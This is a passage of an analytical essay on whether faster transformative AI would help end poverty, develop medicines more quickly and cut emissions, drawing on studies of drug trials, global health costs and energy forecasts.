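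The other half looks more plausible. A cheaper solar panel or a hardier seed can spread without the government's help and benefit even a single farmer. Much richer donors could also afford to give more. If AI doubled world output, the cost of ending extreme poverty would fall from 0.28 percent of output to 0.14 percent. But donors do not pay the 0.28 percent now, so lowering the share may not matter much.

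### What AI has done for poor people so far

AI tools have produced useful but modest gains in poor countries, and the clearest evidence comes from schools. In Nigeria's Edo State, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with a chatbot, guided by teachers. The pupils' scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from more time with a teacher. Any effect on the pupils' earnings would take years to appear.

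India's government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 2025. Farmers who know when the rain will come can avoid planting too early and losing their seed. The number of farmers reached does not measure how much they gained. An earlier review of digital farming advice, mostly simple phone messages, found that it raised yields by about 4 percent.

Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small business owners in Kenya an AI mentor they could message by phone for business advice. On average, it made no difference to business performance. Owners who were already doing well performed about 15 percent better, while those who were struggling did about 8 percent worse, apparently because they asked about harder problems. If that pattern is common, AI advice may help the poorest people least.

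AI also helps find people who need aid. During the pandemic, Togo used machine learning on mobile phone records to choose who would receive emergency cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) found that this method missed 4 to 21 percent fewer of the poor than choosing by region or occupation would have. Using a complete register of households would have missed fewer still, but Togo had no such register.

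Satellite images can also substitute for questionnaires, but not very well. In Togo, payments based only on features an AI model extracted from the images would cost 18 percent more than payments based on household surveys, for the same reduction in poverty. Using both would save 6 percent. The revised *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* calculates that questionnaires would add $16 million to the programme's cost and save $272 million in misdirected payments.

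Perfect knowledge of everyone's living standards would reduce the bill for the 34 countries from $211 billion to $52 billion a year, so better targeting could save at most $159 billion a year. To save close to that much, an AI system would have to track what every household consumes, and many people would consider the surveillance worse than the waste. Using AI to improve targeting takes only narrow systems or general ones that already exist, so it doesn't require a faster transition to transformative AI.

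### Could automation close the way out?

Countries such as South Korea grew rich by using cheap labour to make goods for export. Farm workers who produced very little moved to factories with foreign machinery, where they produced far more. As factories competed for workers, wages rose, and these countries moved on to more complicated products.

Automation can stop wages from rising long before it closes factories. Suppose a sewing machine that needs no operator costs $12,000 a year to run and does the work of four people, or $3,000 per worker replaced. A factory in Dhaka that pays its workers $2,000 a year can still compete. But once wages approach $3,000, buyers will switch to factories that use the machine, perhaps closer to their customers. As the machine gets cheaper, the limit on wages falls. Workers are then no longer on a path to South Korean incomes, even if they all keep their jobs.

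On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argued to Amodei that countries catch up because they have underused labour, and that this no longer works once labour is not what limits production. Amodei replied that philanthropy should play some role, but that growth is stronger when it comes from within a country. He suggested building data centres in Africa and helping people there start drug companies that use AI.

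Hosting data centres would help some African countries, but it is a weak replacement for factories that employ millions. A data centre needs few staff once it is running, and it needs a lot of reliable electricity on a continent where around 600 million people have none. As with an oil field, most of the income would go to the owners and, through taxes, to the government, so poor people would benefit only if the government spent the money on them. Amodei's own worries about corruption therefore apply here.

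Even before modern AI, it was becoming harder for poor countries to grow through manufacturing. In *Premature Deindustrialization*, Dani Rodrik (2016) found that manufacturing's share of jobs peaked in countries such as Britain and Sweden at incomes of around $14,000 a person, in 1990 dollars. In India and much of sub-Saharan Africa, it seems to have peaked at around $700. Xinshen Diao, Margaret McMillan and Rodrik later found that the most productive factories in Ethiopia and Tanzania added few workers because they used machinery designed for rich countries.

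The evidence on how robots in rich countries affect workers in poorer ones is mixed. Marius Faber (2020) found that robots in the United States reduced employment in the regions of Mexico that had supplied the same goods. But Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that when industries in rich countries adopted robots, they bought more from poorer countries, because they expanded and needed more parts and materials. Robots that do one step of a process can create work for people elsewhere who do the other steps, but this would not happen with AI that could do every step.

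Services, which were supposed to be the alternative for countries that had missed out on factories, now look more exposed to AI. Call handling, bookkeeping and routine programming are among the tasks AI does best, and a customer can switch to an AI system without building anything. Countries that depend on exporting these services, such as the Philippines, could lose those exports within a few years.

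The people most at risk of losing income from a rapid transition are the roughly 4 million garment workers in Bangladesh, call-centre staff in Manila, and the relatives who live on the money these workers send home. They are mostly not the extremely poor, who tend to work on small farms or in informal trade. A slower transition would give the garment and call-centre workers more years of wages and might let a few more countries build export industries. It would do little for a farmer in South Sudan, where no such industry is on the way, and a cash payment would help her sooner than a factory or a data centre would.

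## How much sooner would transformative AI improve health, and what could be done without it?

Enough money could end extreme poverty, but Alzheimer's disease has no cure to buy, so the case for hurrying AI is stronger in medicine. Its strength depends on how much of the time it takes to develop a new treatment is spent thinking, and on how many deaths only a new treatment could prevent.

### The case for speed

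In *The costs of caution*, on Planned Obsolescence, Kelsey Piper writes that the world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and that AI able to do their work might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions, each better than the best human. She concludes that anyone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of getting it within years of such AI. She thinks faster AI may be the best hope her grandparents, who are in their nineties, have of living much longer, but she still wants developers to slow down.

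One reader objected that so many researchers would soon be waiting for other steps to finish. Scientists designed the COVID vaccines quickly, but companies then had to test, make and distribute them. Another reader answered that if AI able to do research arrived in 2035 and the cure reached patients in 2040, it would still come 160 years earlier than it would have without AI. That reply works for cures that human researchers would have needed generations to find. If they would have found the same drug in 2037, most of the wait is for testing, and AI saves much less time.

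In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology that would otherwise take 50 to 100. He counts from when AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct experiments as well as analyse them. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent is scarce. Many of the discoveries could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

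He also lists what would hold AI back. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, the necessary data may not exist, and some systems are too complex to predict. Laws and people's habits change slowly, and AI can't get around the laws of physics. For these reasons he doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year.

His predictions about particular diseases are looser. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 percent or more, and notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87 percent in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95 percent. Much of the American decline came from people giving up smoking, which better laboratories would not have sped up.

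### From an idea to an approved drug

A company usually begins with a target, such as a protein that seems to drive a disease, and designs a molecule to act on it. It tests the molecule in animals and then in three phases of human trials.

| Step | Typical time | Share that pass | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target and design a molecule | 2.5 to 5 years | Varies | Shorten most of it |
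| Animal safety tests | About 1 year | Varies | Predict some harmful effects in advance |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | 2.3 years | 52% | Supply safer molecules |
| Phase 2: first signs that it works, in up to several hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% | Choose better targets |
| Phase 3: proof, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 3.3 years | 58% | Find patients faster; allow smaller trials if the drug works very well |
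| Review by the regulator | 1.3 years | 91% | Speed up the paperwork |

*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that the human trials and review together took 10.5 years in 2011–2020. The pass rates cover the same years and come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group. Multiplied together, they imply that about 8 percent of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach patients. Times vary a lot, and some drugs for serious diseases take about three years less.

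Suppose discovering a drug takes five years, and trials and review take seven. If AI makes discovery five times as fast, cutting it to one year, the total falls from twelve years to eight, so patients get the drug only a third sooner. Even if discovery were instant, patients would still wait seven years because of the bottleneck in trials and review.

The drug industry's expectations are similar. Novartis's chief executive expects AI to cut drug development from 12 years to 8 within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed* page. In Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), scientists at several large companies say AI has already cut the time needed to produce new molecules and get them into trials by as much as half.

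The calculation covers only one drug, so it leaves out how many drugs AI might produce. Ten times as many good drug candidates could mean ten times as many treatments eight years later, if there were enough money, clinics and patients to test them all.

### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually fills the lungs with scar tissue, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. At the end of 2019, Insilico Medicine used software to identify a protein called TNIK as a possible drug target, then used other software to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it.

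*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that the work up to a finished drug candidate took about 18 months, compared with a usual four to five years. The company puts the usual time at 2.5 to 4 years, so AI saved about 1 to 3.5 years.

Testing has gone at an ordinary pace. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that after the discovery stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Human trials began in 2021, and the company treated the first Phase 3 patient in September 2026. Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that the company plans to enroll the last patient in November 2028 and have results in December 2029. Approval could come in September 2030, nearly 11 years after the software found the target. Many people who had the disease when the Phase 3 trial began will die before the results are available.

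Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, but finding all 320 patients will take more than two years. Recruiting them in six months would save Insilico about 20 months, perhaps as much as AI saved in discovery. AI might help search medical records for suitable patients, though opening more trial sites would also help and needs no new technology.

The evidence so far is promising but limited. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that in a 12-week trial of 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20, but each group had only about 18 people. Another drug for the disease, pamrevlumab, did well in a Phase 2 trial of 103 patients and then failed in Phase 3 in 2023.

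### Is intelligence what medicine lacks?

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than in medicine, partly because a computer can check each step of a proof against the rules of logic. An AI system can therefore test an idea and, if it fails, try another without waiting for anyone. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days. To find out whether a drug prolongs life, however, researchers have to give it to people and see how long they live.

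Emilia Javorsky emphasises this difference in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026). She is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which opposes the race to superintelligence. Her father died of oesophageal cancer after being diagnosed in 2011, when about 20 percent of patients survived for five years. The figure is now 21.9 percent. She argues that a shortage of intelligence is not the main reason for such slow progress.

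Her first reason is a lack of data. AI does well where it has complete rules or plenty of good examples, and most of biology has neither. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a public database of structures that biologists had measured over 50 years. There is no such database for cancer. The news site Transformer points out that measuring what is inside a cell kills the cell, so researchers can't follow it as it changes. Many older results are in paper notebooks, with important details missing.

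Cancer is also a harder problem than predicting protein shapes. It covers more than 200 diseases, and cells within one tumour differ from each other and keep evolving. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky said that covering the earth in computer chips would not be enough to simulate one minute of a person's biology from the laws of physics.

Weak financial incentives can also hold back treatments. Doctors have to use a new antibiotic sparingly so that bacteria do not become resistant, which makes developing one a poor investment. In *F Cancer*, Marcus repeats Javorsky's example of tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was hard to make and had little time left on its patent, so further trials were difficult to justify financially. Scientists created the first malaria vaccine in 1987, but the WHO did not recommend it for wide use until 2021, partly because the people who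 needed it could not pay much.

Some of Javorsky's numbers weaken her case. She cites an estimate that medical knowledge was doubling every 73 days by 2020, yet says this produced few extra cures. Doubling at that rate means growing 32-fold every year, so the estimate could at most describe the volume of documents. She also says that American drug approvals have been flat for decades, but they rose from about 24 a year in the 2000s to about 50 a year between 2018 and 2024.

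The falling return on research spending is better evidence for her view. The number of new drugs per billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, fell about 80-fold over six decades, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Some of the fall happened because regulators became stricter and new drugs had to beat effective existing ones, but drugs did not become cheap to develop even though scientists learned a great deal about biology in that time.

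Amodei would answer that he means AI that runs laboratories and collects the missing data. How fast it could do so depends partly on robots. Jacob Kimmel, who heads a company working on ageing, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research, where people constantly make small decisions and handle delicate things. AI could direct human technicians in the meantime, but the speed of their manual work would then limit the pace. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, agrees with Javorsky about incentives but thinks she understates how much medicine would gain from better algorithms.

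### Could AI make trials faster?

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on weak drugs, and statistical calculations partly support this. Suppose 20 percent of patients with some cancer survive for five years. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 1,090 patients in each of two groups to show that a drug raises this to 25 percent, but only about 20 in each group to show a rise to 60 percent. If 50 patients join every month, recruitment takes three and a half years for the weak drug and less than a month for the strong one.

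Both trials must then follow their patients for up to five years. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, argues in Transformer that a drug that is more likely to work does not take less time to prove. The strong drug's total time falls from about eight and a half years to five. The doctors in charge might stop the trial sooner if the difference became obvious, but regulators would also want side-effect data from more than 20 people.

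COVID was an unusually favourable case for developing a vaccine quickly. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Amodei thinks approval could have taken two months. The main trial showed a clear result after only 196 infections, 185 of them in the placebo group, and those came quickly in a pandemic. Cases would accumulate much more slowly in a trial for a disease that develops over 20 years.

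Trials can be shorter if researchers measure an early sign of the outcome, called a biomarker, instead of the outcome itself. In the 1990s, regulators began approving HIV drugs because they reduced the amount of virus in the blood, without waiting to see whether they reduced deaths. AI could help find more biomarkers, but it would have to learn from trials that ran long enough to measure the outcome. A plausible biomarker can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and a trial then showed that two of the drugs increased deaths.

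Patients might gain most from a lower failure rate, because a patient needs only one drug that works. Suppose companies test five drugs for a disease at a time, each round takes eight years, and a new round starts only when all five have failed. If each drug has a 10 percent chance of success, the average wait for one that works is about 20 years. With a 30 percent chance, it is under 10 years. Every trial still takes as long as before, so Teslo is right about any single drug, but it takes fewer rounds on average to find one that works.

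Some evidence suggests that choosing targets better would help. Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics linked their target to the disease. AI-discovered drugs have not yet shown the same advantage. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 passed Phase 2, which is about average. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves as intended, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. With only ten drugs tested, the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The good Phase 1 results may also reflect a preference for familiar targets, an explanation that *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes to Andreas Bender and colleagues.

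### Results so far

American regulators had not approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis that succeeded in two late-stage trials in 2025 and is due for a decision in early 2027. Its designers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, so whether it counts depends on the definition of "AI-discovered". Other candidates have failed. Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited benefit, and BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after disappointing results for its lead drug.

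Claims about AI's effect on research also need checking. In *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?* (2026), Piper recalls a widely shared but fraudulent paper by a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which reported that scientists with AI tools discovered 44 percent more materials.

In August 2026 Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (quoted in Willison 2026). He added that people would believe AI could cure cancer once it had done so. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he sees "early glimmers" of important results in biology. His prediction in *Machines of Loving Grace* is about the years after much more powerful AI arrives, so the lack of cures in 2026 does not refute it, but it does mean that the medical case for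 speed still rests on forecasts.

### Deaths that existing tools could prevent

Many people die of conditions that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Margaret Kruk and colleagues (2018) compared deaths in 137 low- and middle-income countries with those in rich countries that have good health systems. They estimated that 15.6 million fewer people would have died in 2016 if the poorer countries had matched the rich countries' death rates. That is about 43,000 deaths a day, and more than a quarter of all deaths in the world that year. Public health measures such as clean water and tobacco control could have prevented 7 million of the 15.6 million deaths, and good medical care the rest.

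Several groups have estimated what it would cost to save some of these lives. In 2013 the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health, a panel of economists and health experts led by Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers, published its first report, *Global Health 2035*, which covered infections and the deaths of mothers and children. In 2022 the NCD Countdown 2030 collaborators estimated the cost of a package of 21 measures against heart disease, cancer and other non-infectious diseases.

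| Programme | Extra cost | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet Commission, 2013 | About $70 billion a year for 20 years | Rising to about 10 million a year by 2035 | Roughly $14,000 |
| NCD Countdown 2030 | $18 billion a year for 8 years | 39 million in total | $3,700 |
| Charities recommended by GiveWell | Varies | Varies | About $3,000 to $5,500 |

The first figure in the last column is based on a steady rise in deaths prevented, starting from zero. By the final year the cost is nearer $7,000. The charity evaluator GiveWell chooses the best places to spend an extra donation on things like malaria nets, so its figures are lower than a whole country would achieve. The two large programmes together would cost $88 billion a year, less than 0.1 percent of world output. The Commission also assumed that scientists would keep inventing better tools, so existing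 tools alone would save fewer than 10 million lives a year.

The Commission's later report, *Global Health 2050* (2024), sets the goal of halving the chance of dying before 70, from 31 percent for someone born today to about 15 percent for someone born in 2050. The Commission recommends concentrating on 15 groups of conditions, including malaria, tuberculosis, childhood infections, heart disease and cancers linked to tobacco.

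It ranks tobacco taxes among the most important measures. Smoking kills more than 7 million people a year. Prabhat Jha and Richard Peto (2014) estimated that tripling tobacco taxes worldwide would roughly double the price of cigarettes, cut smoking by about a third and prevent 200 million deaths this century. The taxes would bring in more money than they cost governments, although people who keep smoking would pay more. Most of the benefit would take decades to arrive unless current smokers quit, and tobacco companies fight such taxes hard.

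Money alone would not be enough. Of the 8.6 million deaths that medical care could have prevented, Kruk and colleagues attributed 5 million to poor care and 3.6 million to people getting no care. A clinic with the right pills saves few people if the nurse misses the diagnosis. Cheap pills treat high blood pressure well, but fewer than a quarter of the 1.4 billion adults with the condition have it under control. Donors have also been cutting health aid.

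Current AI can help here. In 2025 Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI reported on a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits in which some staff had an AI system that warned them about possible mistakes. Those staff made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment than the others. The study did not show that patients recovered better, and OpenAI helped to run it. If the benefits are real, clinics can have them without waiting for more powerful AI.

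Human researchers will also keep developing treatments. Lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, prevents HIV almost completely. In a 2024 trial, none of the 2,134 young women who received it caught the virus. Its American list price is over $28,000 a year, but manufacturers have agreed to sell copies in poorer countries for about $40 a year from 2027. If transformative AI arrived later, whatever it could add to discoveries like this one would be delayed, but human researchers would still make them.

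### Ageing

More than half of the people who die each year are 70 or older. Existing medicine can often postpone their deaths by a few years, but not by decades, because an adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. If doctors cure an 80-year-old woman's cancer, for example, her age still puts her at high risk of heart disease and dementia.

If cancer causes a fifth of the risk of death at every age, removing it would lower everyone's risk to that of someone about two and a half years younger. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (1990) estimated from American data that eliminating cancer would add about three years to life expectancy. Amodei expects lifespans to reach 150, partly because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, though he acknowledges that this gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. To add another 75 years by reducing the risk of death,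 medicine would have to cut it at every age to less than one six-hundredth of its present level. Curing diseases one at a time could not do that, so researchers would have to slow or reverse ageing itself.

Nobody knows how to do this in people, and existing health programmes are no substitute. Bostrom's argument for speed relies heavily on such treatments. AI could save the most time here if human researchers would otherwise need a century. These treatments would also take the longest to prove, because a trial that waited to see who reached 120 would last longer than its scientists' careers. Amodei thinks the field's greatest need may be reliable biomarkers of ageing.

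Some medical research is delayed by a lack of money rather than a lack of intelligence. About ten years ago, Nir Barzilai and colleagues designed a six-year trial to find out whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays the diseases of old age. It would need 3,000 volunteers and cost $30 million to $50 million. Metformin's patent expired long ago, so no company stands to make much from a good result, and by 2025 the researchers had still not raised the money.

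## Does cutting emissions depend on transformative AI?

Technologies already on the market, such as solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars, would deliver about 65 percent of the emissions cuts needed in 2050 to reach net zero, according to a 2023 estimate by the International Energy Agency. AI could help develop the remaining technologies, but most of the near-term work is building more of what already exists.

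### Emissions and clean energy in 2026

Emissions have nearly stopped growing, but they are not clearly falling. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their yearly emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The IEA's latest World Energy Outlook suggests that carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, according to Evans's Carbon Brief article *IEA* (2026). UNEP thinks it is too soon to tell. Fossil fuel emissions still rose that year, and a quieter year for wildfires helped offset the increase.

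The IEA expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century. UNEP expects 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their climate plans, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

Clean energy is growing fast. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that solar power met over a quarter of the growth in world energy demand in 2025, more than any other source. About one in four new cars was electric. The disruption of oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 gave importing countries another reason to switch, and 25 countries have announced policies to promote electrification since February, according to Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026). But new clean supply has mostly added to fossil fuels rather than replaced them. Beer (2026) notes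 in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* that fossil fuel demand falls only slightly in four of the IEA outlook's five scenarios.

### What is on the market already

In 2021 the IEA calculated that almost half of the emissions cuts needed in 2050 would have to come from technologies that were not yet on the market. By 2023 that share had fallen to around 35 percent, because of progress in batteries and a stronger market for technologies such as solar panels. Most of the technologies still missing are for heavy industry and long-distance transport. The IEA also found in 2021 that existing technologies could deliver nearly all the cuts needed by 2030.

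A technology can be on the market for years without being widely used. The IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) tracks 640 energy technologies and finds about 115 that companies sell but hardly anyone uses. Almost 80 of them had been available for more than five years. Since 2020, for example, companies have announced plants that could make 105 million tonnes of near-zero-emission steel a year, about 5 percent of world production, but the IEA's *Deployment of clean energy technologies, materials and fuels* reports that they have committed the money for only a twentieth of that. The steel costs more, and few customers will pay extra for it. A new technology invented by AI would not help much either unless it was cheaper than what people use now.

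### Why clean energy gets cheaper as people build more of it

The cost of many manufactured goods falls by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This percentage is the learning rate. For solar panels it has been roughly 20 percent, so:

*Cost = starting cost × 0.8 ^ (number of doublings)*

Suppose a panel costs $100 when factories have made a million of them, and the price falls by 20% each time that total doubles. The price will be $80 at 2 million panels, $64 at 4 million and $51 at 8 million. After 12 years, it will be $41 if the total doubles every three years, or $64 if it doubles every six. Coal, oil and gas prices have risen and fallen for more than a century without a similar downward trend, since new deposits tend to be harder to reach than earlier ones.

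In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and three colleagues at Oxford compared three futures for the whole energy system, using a forecasting method they had tested on the past costs of dozens of technologies. In the fast transition, solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water) keep growing at their recent rates for about a decade, and fossil fuels are nearly gone by 2050. This would cost about $12 trillion less than continuing with fossil fuels, before counting any benefit to the climate. The slow transition would cost more than the fast one, because people would buy fuel for longer and the cheap equipment would arrive later.

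The $12 trillion estimate depends on production causing costs to fall. The economist William Nordhaus (2014) objected that costs might fall over time anyway, and that people might then buy more because prices are lower. In that case, a learning rate estimated from the data would be too high, and waiting would be a better idea than Way and colleagues suggest. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer (2022) tested this with American weapons production in the Second World War, when the army ordered more planes and guns because of the war, not because they had become cheap. Production experience explained about half of the fall in costs, and the passage of time explained the rest. This result supports the $12 trillion estimate only in part. Farmer worked on both studies.

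The forecasts have held up well for two of the four technologies, solar panels and batteries. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* finds that by 2025 the world was installing both at about the rate that the IEA's first net-zero scenario had set for 2030. Battery prices are 75 percent lower than in 2015. Wind has grown more slowly than expected, and the research firm BloombergNEF reported in 2024 that electrolysers had become over 50 percent more expensive. Interest rates also rose after 2022, which raises the cost of solar and wind more than gas because nearly all their costs are upfront. A fast transition probably still saves money in electricity and cars, but the case is much weaker for anything that needs cheap hydrogen.

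### Grids, permits, finance and owners

The IEA reports that about 80 percent of the world's solar and wind power now costs less than power from coal or gas would. But that comparison leaves out the cost of delivering the power when customers want it. In 2023 the agency counted at least 3,000 gigawatts of renewable projects waiting for a grid connection. A new high-voltage line typically takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and build, while a solar or wind farm takes 1 to 5. Yearly investment in grids and similar infrastructure has grown by about 40 percent since 2020, to $430 billion.

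In poor countries, the main obstacle to cutting emissions is often the cost of borrowing. A solar farm might cost $1,000 per kilowatt to build, run for 25 years, and produce 1,750 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt, with upkeep of $15 a year per kilowatt. If the developer pays 5 percent interest, the electricity costs 4.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 10 percent, it costs 7.2 cents. High interest rates raise the cost of electricity from a gas plant less, because much of that cost is fuel. Developing countries estimate that they need about $5.3 trillion to carry out their climate plans, according to Mongabay-India's *India recorded world's largest absolute rise in emissions, finds UNEP* (2025).

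Owners of fossil fuel assets also lose money if the transition succeeds. Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues (2022) estimated that oil and gas producers could lose more than $1 trillion in future profits, and that private investors in rich countries would bear most of the loss. Many of Asia's coal plants are less than 15 years old and could run for decades more. Business Today's *UN emissions gap report warns world still on course for up to* (2025) quotes Rachel Cleetus, of the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, who blames "continued obstruction by fossil fuel interests" and inaction by rich countries.

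AI can help with the first of these problems. In 2025, Google and PJM, the eastern American grid operator, began working on AI tools to speed up the studies a power plant needs before it can connect. The IEA thinks sensors and AI could free up as much as 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing lines by showing operators when a line can safely carry more. Neither would bring the interest rate on bank loans to Zambia down to 5 percent.

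### How much could AI save?

In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, or 5 percent of emissions from energy. It based this on how much energy AI had saved in particular uses, such as running a building's heating, tuning a factory or planning delivery routes. The IEA did not predict that these uses would become widespread. It found no momentum behind such wide adoption, and listed missing data, poor digital infrastructure and a lack of skills among the obstacles.

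Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the British government's 2006 review of climate change, and colleagues got a higher figure in *Green and intelligent* (2025). They estimated that AI could cut emissions in three sectors by a total of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, by improving clean technologies and speeding up their adoption.

| In 2035 | Billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| AI savings, IEA, if existing uses become widespread | 1.4 |
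| AI savings in electricity, Stern and colleagues | 1.8 |
| AI savings in meat and dairy, Stern and colleagues | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| AI savings in cars, Stern and colleagues | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Data-centre emissions, IEA | 0.3, or 0.5 if AI grows very fast |
| Data-centre and AI emissions, Stern and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Gap between countries' pledges and UNEP's lowest 1.5°C path | 16 |

Nearly all the uncertainty in Stern's total comes from food. The top of the range is based on AI helping to make substitutes good and cheap enough to replace up to half the meat and dairy people would otherwise eat. That seems unlikely by 2035, given that American sales of plant-based meat have been falling since 2021.

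Even the IEA's smaller figure depends heavily on adoption. If savings rise in proportion to use, adoption needs to reach only about 21 percent of the level the IEA calls widespread to offset the 0.3 billion tonnes that data centres emit, or 36 percent if AI grows very fast. That seems achievable, but some savings will disappear as people respond to them, for example by driving more when AI makes driving cheaper. Oil companies also use AI to find and pump oil. If everything went as well as Stern and colleagues hope, AI would still close at most a third of the gap.

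Most of these savings don't need transformative AI either. The IEA's estimate covers only existing applications, so a building manager can start using them now.

### What data centres use

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world total, and the IEA estimates that their use grew by 17 percent in 2025. In its main projection, they use around 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, a little more than Japan uses today and just under 3 percent of the expected world total. Its projections for 2035 range from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours. Some of this electricity is for uses other than AI, such as storing photographs and streaming films.

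Generating electricity for data centres produced about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, roughly 0.5 percent of emissions from burning fuel. A new data centre matters a lot to the people who live nearby and share its grid, but cement and steel production each do far more to warm the climate. World electricity demand will grow by 3.6 percent in 2026, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*. Industry, air conditioning and electric vehicles are adding to that demand, as well as data centres.

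### New materials, fusion and carbon removal

People want transformative AI for bigger advances than making delivery vans 10 percent more efficient. Amodei hopes for better clean energy and ways of taking carbon out of the air. Neither the IEA's figures nor Stern's upper estimate accounts for such a breakthrough.

Better materials would help cut emissions almost everywhere, from batteries to steel. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that an AI system called GNoME had predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, found little evidence in the results of compounds that were at once new, believable and useful. AI systems in 2026 are far better at reasoning, but someone still has to make the material, test it for years and build a factory. Only 3 percent of the technologies the IEA tracks moved up two steps of development in five years.

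Fusion would supply steady power with almost no fuel. AI is already helping to develop it. In 2022 a DeepMind system learned to shape the hot plasma inside a Swiss experimental reactor. The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) describes fusion as close to a first demonstration, but its fuel cycle and materials as not ready for large-scale use. A reactor's inner wall has to survive years of bombardment by neutrons, and simulations can only partly replace testing. If the first one-gigawatt plant opens in 2035, capacity would have to double every two years to reach about 1,000 gigawatts by 2055, which would be extraordinarily fast for such complex technology. That would be enough for a quarter of the electricity the world uses now, but solar will also have had 30 more years to get cheaper.

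Carbon removal is the strongest of the three cases, because the world can no longer return to 1.5°C without it. UNEP's lowest path requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century. Forests can take up some of that, but machines that filter it from the air are expensive and have removed very little so far. Spread over 50 years, the total is 6.4 billion tonnes a year, and removing that much with today's machines would take energy equal to around 40 percent of the world's present electricity use. The theoretical minimum is about a fifteenth of the energy those machines use, so a better-designed material could help a lot. But captured carbon is not worth much, so somebody would have to pay for its removal. Even at $100 a tonne, far below current prices, removing all 320 billion tonnes would cost $32 trillion. The IEA reports that several first-of-a-kind plants, including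 some for capturing carbon from the air, have needed emergency funding or cut jobs.

### Waiting for a breakthrough

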